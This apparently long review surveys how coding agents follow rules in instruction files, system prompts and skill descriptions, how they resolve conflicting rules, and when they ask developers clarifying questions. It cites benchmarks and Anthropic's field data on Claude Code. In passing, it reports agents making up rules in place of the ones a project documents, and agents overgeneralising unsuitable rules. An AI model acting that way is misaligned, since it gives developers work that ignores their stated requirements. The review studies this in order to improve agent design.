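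Twelve models each followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that Huang and colleagues could score. Some of that is coincidence, because an agent may do what a rule requires without having read it. The researchers therefore looked separately at rules that oppose models' usual behaviour, which they identified partly by running tasks without the rule. Every model did worse on these, by 5.8 percentage points on average. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model took part in about 87% of the verdicts, and when another model judged a small sample again, the two agreed only 62% of the time.

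These tasks can't show which surface prevails when rules conflict, because each surface carried different rules. To test this, the researchers ran a separate pilot of 916 runs with nine older models and four pairs of contradictory style rules. They put one rule of a pair on one surface and its opposite on another. In other runs they swapped the two, so that a model's preference for one rule couldn't decide the overall result. A program that used no language model determined which rule the agent had followed. The researchers then ranked the surfaces for each model by the number of conflicts in which the agent followed that surface's rule.

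| Surface | Average rank in clashes (1 is strongest) | Rules followed in the main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 | 73.6% |
| Project file | 2.22 | 79.1% |
| User's request | 2.22 | 54.5% |
| Tool description | 3.78 | 83.1% |
| Skill description | 4.56 | 78.6% |

The 54.5% isn't comparable with the other rates, because every scored rule in the user's requests opposed the models' usual behaviour.

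The exact tie at the top between the developer's prompt and the project file contradicts the convention that the prompt overrides the file. Huang and colleagues' estimates of each surface's strength imply that agents would follow the prompt over the project file in about 49% of conflicts. They would follow the project file over a skill description in about 87%, although they followed the two almost equally often in the main tasks. The researchers present the order as a tendency across models, not a fixed hierarchy. It held in 97% of their statistical resamples, but only six of the nine models showed it individually. The order also rests on four style conflicts, which are a narrow basis for predicting what agents do when a developer asks for a change without tests.

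In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 32 cases, each with a single contradiction between two of three sources: the system prompt, the project file and the user's request. When the request contradicted the project file, eight models followed the request 82% of the time on average, with a range of 66.7% to 95.7%. Every model also followed the system prompt more often than the project file when those two conflicted.

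The models' behavior was less predictable when the system prompt conflicted with the request, and it depended on the rule. Six of the eight models always obeyed a ban on `git reset --hard`, a command that can destroy work, even when the user demanded its use. But when the user wanted detail, no model kept to a 300-word limit more than 67% of the time. If the same is true of project files, developers can override a style rule more easily than a safety rule, which is probably what most teams would want.

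The two studies may disagree because their users differed in how firmly they spoke. In one of Ding and colleagues' published examples, the user claims to be unable to understand anything without emoji, whereas in Huang and colleagues' sample wording, the user simply asks for a compact summary. The studies also used different models and agent programs. Ding and colleagues had a language model judge which side won each clash, and they had only about ten cases of each kind.

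How conflicting instructions are delivered also affects which one a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of contradictory instructions and varied only the delivery. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. Claude Code and Codex send the typed task in a later message than the instruction file, which may make the model more likely to follow the task when the two conflict. However, the experiment used short exchanges instead of real coding sessions and didn't include any of Anthropic's models.

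### When the developer states no exception

Rules that do not fit the task matter even though developers can override them in the prompt, because an override helps only if the developer states the exception. If developers remember to do so on half of the tasks that need one, and the agent follows the request in 82% of clashes, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, the override works on only 41% of those tasks.

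The reply is weakest where mistakes do the most harm. A developer who hasn't thought about lost responses from the bank won't ask for extra care with refunds, so nothing in the request will override the lax rule. When a rule conflicts with the task, the developer may not know the rule exists. Someone who asks the agent to stop an API from exposing home addresses probably won't add "even though AGENTS.md forbids removing a field". The request arguably implies that permission, but the agent has to infer it, and other programs may depend on the field, so the agent should ask before removing it.

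A written order of precedence also can't help when a request doesn't say what standard the work should meet, even if agents follow the order perfectly. Xu and Wu's sentence shows that agents can follow such an order closely, but their sentence ranks existing code above documentation. None of the experiments described here tested a line that ranks the request above the file, such as "If my request and this file disagree, follow my request".

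### Scoped rules

The argument for scoped rules is that an agent can't misapply a rule that never enters its context. None of the experiments described here tested whether scoping reduces overgeneralization. In the closest one, McMillan's, adding files with local conventions to two subfolders did not significantly change compliance with a rule in the root file. Splitting up a file may therefore do little harm to compliance with the rules left in the root, but this result doesn't show that the agent applied the local rules correctly.

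Scoping rules by folder works when all the code in a folder needs the same standard. It would protect the refund tool if all the refund code were in one folder, but not if its retry logic were in a module that every tool shares.

A team might instead put its lenient rules for temporary scripts in a skill. This may be risky if the root file still requires tests for everything, because agents in Huang and colleagues' pilot usually followed project files over skill descriptions when the two conflicted. The team should narrow the root rule first.

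### Written exceptions

A team can also write the exception next to the rule: "Add tests for every change to the service. Temporary scripts don't need tests." The evidence on whether this helps is indirect and mixed.

In McMillan's experiment, the contradictory rule was a general ban on comments inside functions, so the required marker comment was in effect an exception. The ban didn't make agents omit the marker more often. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that agents can follow a specific instruction despite a broader one that conflicts with it, at least when they only have to add a trivial marker.

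Tsuchida and colleagues found that agents followed a rule less often when it began with "if". In a study by Huang and colleagues, agents followed conditional rules slightly more often than plain commands (79.7% against 76.0%), but that study compared different rules, whereas Tsuchida and colleagues changed only the wording of one. It therefore seems better to state the main rule directly and put the exception in its own sentence than to attach a string of conditions to the rule.

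The exception should also be recognisable as one. Dos Santos and colleagues quote a file from the inkline project in which one line puts new components in `packages/ui/components` and another puts them in `packages/components`. A reader can't tell whether the second line is an exception or a mistake.

A general exception, such as "Apply these rules only where they suit the task", would save the team from listing cases. Yoon and colleagues tested a prompt like this on four models.

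| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, before and after | Suitable preferences applied, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5%, 12.8% | 88.7%, 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2%, 40.7% | 87.6%, 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0%, 14.0% | 87.9%, 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0%, 21.5% | 87.3%, 86.6% |

The reductions are large, but exceptions are usually rare. If a rule doesn't suit 10 tasks out of 100, Claude's rates imply about 16 mistakes without the prompt and 15 with it, because the prompt prevents about four misapplications but adds nearly three omissions on ordinary tasks. In a strict repository the prompt could make results worse overall, since a missing safeguard may do far more damage than an unnecessary test.

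*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) describes a more deliberate version, in which the model labels each stored preference "Apply" or "Suppress" before it writes its answer. It should suppress any preference that is irrelevant, inappropriate, or in conflict with what the user intends, so the test covers both overgeneralization and task conflict. A coding agent could label the rules in its instruction file the same way before starting work, and the developer could check the labels, but nobody appears to have tried this.

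### "Ask if unsure" lines

None of the experiments described here added a line like "Ask if you are unsure" to an instruction file and measured whether the agent asked at the right moments. It might not, since an agent given a clear rule may not be unsure. In Laddha and colleagues' experiment, where two instructions openly contradicted each other, the models mentioned the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the instructions. Claude Code did much better in Xu and Wu's experiment, but mentioned the conflict only after it had finished.

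A line that names an event is probably more dependable, because the agent can recognise the event without judging its own confidence. The internal tools team could write: "Before you change code that moves money, ask what should happen if it runs twice." This would have caught the refund problem despite the lax rules around it, and it wouldn't affect work on the charts. For conflicts between a task and the rules, a team could write: "If you can't complete a task without breaking one of these rules, stop and ask which should give way." The agent would then ask before removing the field that exposes home addresses, but would still write the log script without asking.

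## Asking the developer instead: experiments and usage data

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which coding agents can ask about details missing from a task. The answers improve the results considerably, but agents overlook many of the gaps unless someone presses them to ask. Almost all their questions are about what the code should do, so the experiments are only indirect evidence on whether an agent would ask how robust the code should be or how long people will use it.

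### Tasks with missing details

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mainly by cutting code snippets and error messages. Another copy of GPT-4o played the developer. It had the full issue and the locations of the files to change, and it answered questions about anything else by saying it didn't have that information.

When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, every model solved significantly more tasks than it did with the shortened issue alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate reached 89% of what it achieved with the full issue. But the agents almost never asked questions unless instructed to.

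In a separate test, agents received either a full or a shortened issue and chose whether to ask questions. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, it failed to ask about 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. These models are old now, and the gaps in the shortened issues were more obvious than most.

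A follow-up, *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), used GPT-5 to remove particular kinds of information from the same issues. One model wrote questions, GPT-5 answered them from the full issue, and a separate coding agent then did the work.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), human annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks, half coding tasks and half database queries. Some gaps were missing values, and others were ambiguous or contradictory requirements. A model compared each of the agent's questions with the list of gaps. It gave the stored answer if the question matched a gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

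The most realistic experiment is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its 100 tasks come from freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The researchers used recorded conversations between clients and freelancers to work out what each client's request had left out. A model played the client, and a second model checked its replies for accuracy. The agent could ask as many questions as it liked before it started building the software, but none after that.

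| Experiment and coding model | No answers | Agent could ask | Full details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), Seed OSS 36B with GPT-5's questions | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding tasks | Near zero | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, coding tasks | Near zero | 9.4% | 69.1% |

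The rates in Trinh and colleagues' experiment are so low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. On coding tasks, the four models they tested found between 24% and 36% of the gaps. If an agent had an independent 36% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four on fewer than 2% of tasks.

The acceptance tests may also explain part of the large gains in Li and colleagues' experiment. The tests relied on how the client would run the software and on its expected inputs and outputs, and the agents were explicitly told to find out these details. An agent that couldn't ask might have written sound software and failed because it chose a different output format.

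### What the questions were about

For their follow-up, Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied 112 issues that expert reviewers had marked as badly incomplete. They sorted the missing information into six categories:

- the error that occurs;
- the behaviour that should occur instead;
- how to implement the change;
- outside references, such as a link to documentation;
- the steps that reproduce the problem;
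- software versions and settings.

Another 50 issues required no new category. None of the six categories covers how long the code has to last, what happens if it fails, or how thoroughly to test it. Most of that falls outside the definition of missing information, which includes only what an agent needed to write a correct patch.

The rules of the HiL-Bench experiment exclude quality expectations even more clearly. Each gap had to prevent correct completion of the task and have a single unambiguous answer. "How much error handling do you want?" meets neither condition, so an agent that asked it would have received the reply "irrelevant question" and lost points for precision. In the freelance tasks, a typical question would be which cancellations qualify for a refund, which matters to the client but concerns what the program does rather than the quality of its code.

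Research on non-functional requirements mostly leaves out asking the developer questions. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) compares ways to write such requirements into a prompt, and supplies the model with standards for performance, reliability and maintainability. *SWE-NFI* (2026) measures how well agents improve qualities such as error handling. In that study, Claude Code preserved existing behaviour in 70% of cases.

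*iReDev* (2025) comes closer to asking the right questions. It describes a group of AI agents that interview simulated stakeholders and write a specification. The specification template has a layer for quality expectations such as performance and data privacy, and one of the simulated stakeholders provides security rules and growth targets. A coding agent could ask similar questions about a single task, but someone would still have to test whether it asks them at the right times.

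### Developers who don't know the answer

The simulated developers in these experiments had the missing information. Real developers may not, especially when the question is about robustness.

For *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 64 tasks around this problem, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. In their main example, which resembles the refund tool described earlier, a user asks for a module that retries timed-out payments, unaware that most of them went through. The payment records show this, but the user has never looked at them. If the agent asked "Should I handle duplicate charges?", the user might well say there aren't any.

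Agents could ask the user, read files and run experiments, but success for the eight strongest models still fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received the user's partial request instead of the full requirements. The highest success rate with the partial request was 28.1%. In 25 of 100 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the main fault was that the agent made up a rule instead of following the one the project documented.

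Real sessions contain similar gaps. Liu and colleagues analysed 100 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project. This favours checking the project before asking the developer, as the Claude Sonnet models did in the first experiment. It also supports the earlier point that an instruction file can pass on an experienced colleague's knowledge, in a line such as "Payments must be safe to retry".

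### Training agents to ask better questions

Agents can learn to ask fewer and more useful questions. *Asking What Matters* trained a small model by rewarding questions that the full issue could answer and that were about information likely to help. The coding agent solved 36.8% of tasks with this model's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's, but the small model asked 3.0 questions per task while GPT-5 asked 5.1. The full issue answered only about 37% of either model's questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions at all, so useless questions can cancel out the benefit of good ones.

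This kind of training could teach the model not to ask about quality expectations, such as how long a fix has to last. Bug reports rarely include that information, so the question would count as unanswerable even if the developer could answer it in three words.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, rewarding it both for finding gaps and for avoiding irrelevant questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and what it learned on coding tasks carried over to database queries and vice versa. *CONTRA* instead proposes many questions and then filters them. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did.

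*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that, like Dong and colleagues' method, weighs the value of an answer before asking a question. On simulated household tasks, it asked a fifth as many questions as a model trained to clarify, and satisfied the user's preferences 13% to 15% better. It also asked less when the user could easily correct the result afterwards. That rule would make sense for code too, since a developer can easily add a missing test tomorrow but can't easily take back a renamed field once customers' programs have broken. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

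### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best field data, drawn from 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became harder, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

This seems to contradict the experiments, where agents rarely asked unless encouraged. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and the product has features that prompt questions. The field data also can't show how many gaps Claude missed, because nobody knows what each request left out. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

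The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Quality is most likely to come up in the first category, for example when the agent offers a choice between a quick patch and a thorough repair. Anthropic doesn't break the category down further, so the share of such questions is unknown. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented people from checking the sessions.

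The post describes how users supervise the agent, but not how they answered the questions or whether they found them useful. New users let Claude Code run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Many developers evidently prefer to let the agent start and correct it as it goes. They can convey a quality standard this way, but only if they are watching and notice that something is missing.

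### The cost and timing of interruptions

None of these studies measured how much working time a developer loses to an agent's question. Simulated developers answer at once and never lose their train of thought. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies of people at work. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes, and Mark and colleagues (2008) measured how hard it is to recover from one.

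The earlier example, which assumed one two-minute question per task, may be optimistic. When they had to ask, Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and GPT-5 roughly five. At two minutes each, five questions would take ten minutes, though a developer can probably answer them faster as a batch.

People who run several agents also have to manage competing questions. Wang and colleagues mention an internal study at Anthropic in which employees described juggling requests from their agents and building tools to sort them. In their own model, an agent can submit a question, keep searching for the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds one. They also propose a method for choosing which question to answer first, based on how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In simulations, this method cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask.

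The value of an answer also depends on when the agent gets it. Gulati and colleagues tested this by inserting the missing detail at fixed points in the agent's work, instead of waiting for the agent to ask. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail | Answer after 10% of the work | Answer late in the work | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, in tasks that use online tools | 78% | 39% (after 70%) | 40% |
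| A rule or threshold, in coding tasks | 81% | 68% (after 90%) | 56% |

A quality expectation is more like a rule than a goal, so a late answer may still be useful. The coding result is tentative because the experiment used only 18 versions of coding tasks.

The same paper recorded when three models asked questions of their own accord in office tasks that were missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came about halfway through on average. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. That seems harsh, since every task had something missing, although agents could complete some anyway.

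### Plan modes and unattended runs

Coding tools let agents ask the developer questions before writing code. According to Trinh and colleagues, Claude Code has a question tool, AskUserQuestion, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. The AI Agent Index's product profile, *Claude Code*, compares the tool's plan mode to a simple chatbot. With automatic approval on, Claude Code can take many steps by itself but still asks for clarification as needed.

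A written plan lets the developer correct a wrong standard before the agent writes any code. If the plan includes "no tests, since this is a one-off script", a developer who wants a lasting tool can object in a few seconds. But if the plan doesn't mention tests, the developer has no stated decision to object to. A team could prevent this by adding a line to its instruction file: "In every plan, list the tests you will add and any safeguard you will leave out."

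Planning alone doesn't reveal gaps. Liu and colleagues tried a simple two-step version in which the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. The success rate stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell for the other two models. The agents often stopped exploring too early, so their plans covered only part of what the task required.

When an agent runs overnight or in an automated pipeline, nobody can answer its questions. The obvious remedy is to have it ask everything first, as in the freelance tasks. The original conversations give this some support, since in those where requirements emerged after the client's first message, an average of 69% of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

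However, an agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't found. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data and only 11% from the task description alone. The agent should therefore read the relevant code, not just the request, before the developer leaves.

Some questions will still come up later, when the agent has only the file to consult. A line such as "Ask before you add a production dependency" isn't enough in an unattended run, because it doesn't specify what to do if nobody replies. The team could add, "If nobody can answer, finish the work without the dependency and explain what is missing."

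### Files and questions compared

No experiment in this section compared the work of agents given an instruction file with that of agents allowed to ask questions, using the same tasks. McMillan's experiment provides only weak evidence that a file can replace some questions. The comparison below therefore combines separate findings with reasoning.

| Situation | Instruction file | Question |
|---|---|---|
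| The team has changed its standard | Wrong until someone edits it | Right, if the agent has a reason to ask |
| The rule's author didn't foresee this kind of task | May impose the wrong standard | Gets the intent for this task |
| The task requires breaking a rule | Can't settle the matter unless someone foresaw it | Lets the developer decide which gives way |
| The developer lacks the knowledge to answer | Can pass on a colleague's experience | May get a guess |
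| The developer is in a hurry | Unaffected | May get a careless answer |
| Nobody is available | Still applies | Gets no answer |
| A colleague starts a similar task | Applies again at no extra cost | Has to be asked again, unless someone recorded the answer |

Asking the developer works better than relying on the instruction file in the first three situations, where the file is wrong for the task, but worse in the others. In the first two, however, the agent may have no reason to ask.

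### Combining the two

A team can use the file for its usual standard and save questions for tasks that look like exceptions. For example, a developer on the billing service asks for a CSV export of invoices "for Friday's audit". The agent could proceed as follows:

1. It takes the default from AGENTS.md, which requires tests and validation.
2. It checks the request for signs of an exception. "For Friday's audit" suggests that people may use the export only once.
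3. It searches the project for an answer, such as an earlier audit script or an issue about regular exports, and finds nothing.
4. It asks one specific question: "Will anyone use this export after Friday? If not, I'll write a one-off script without tests."
5. While it waits, it writes the database query, which both versions need.
6. The developer replies that finance will want the export every month, and adds that exports must never include card numbers. The agent builds the full version.
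7. It separates the two parts of the answer. The monthly use concerns only this export, so it goes into the description of the change. The rule about card numbers applies to all exports, so the agent proposes a new line for AGENTS.md in the same pull request.

*Asking What Matters* found that answerable questions ask for something small and concrete, as the fourth step's question does. "What are your quality requirements?" would be much harder to answer. The fourth step's question also includes what the agent will do with each answer, so the developer doesn't have to work that out.

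The last step is the riskiest because if the agent had written "Exports don't need tests" after a hurried reply, it would have turned one person's answer into a default for the whole team. A colleague should review the new line as carefully as the code. That may take deliberate effort, since dos Santos and colleagues found that teams seldom discuss such changes.

Some answers should outlast the conversation but may not need a permanent rule. For these, Eisele's template keeps active decisions in `DECISIONS.md`, which the agent must read before it changes the architecture. `SESSION.md` records where unfinished work stopped. This keeps the main file short but adds two more files that can go out of date.

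The combination saves time only if the agent recognises exceptions well enough. The next table applies the detection rates from the experiments to the earlier example of 100 tasks with 10 exceptions, assuming one question at a time. In that example, asking on every task took 200 minutes and using the file alone took 230.

| Detection rates taken from | Exceptions caught | Questions asked | Total time |
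|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, tasks with hidden gaps | 3.5 | 13 | 204 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tasks with hidden gaps | 3.6 | 8 | 191 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, obvious gaps, questions allowed | 5.6 | 13 | 172 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, obvious gaps, questions strongly encouraged | 8.2 | 11 | 129 minutes |

All four beat the file alone, but when the gaps are hidden, the combination takes about as long as asking every time. Newer models may do better. Until someone tests them on quality expectations, a team can make exceptions more obvious by listing their signs in its file, such as a deadline in the request, the words "demo" or "one-off", or code that moves money.
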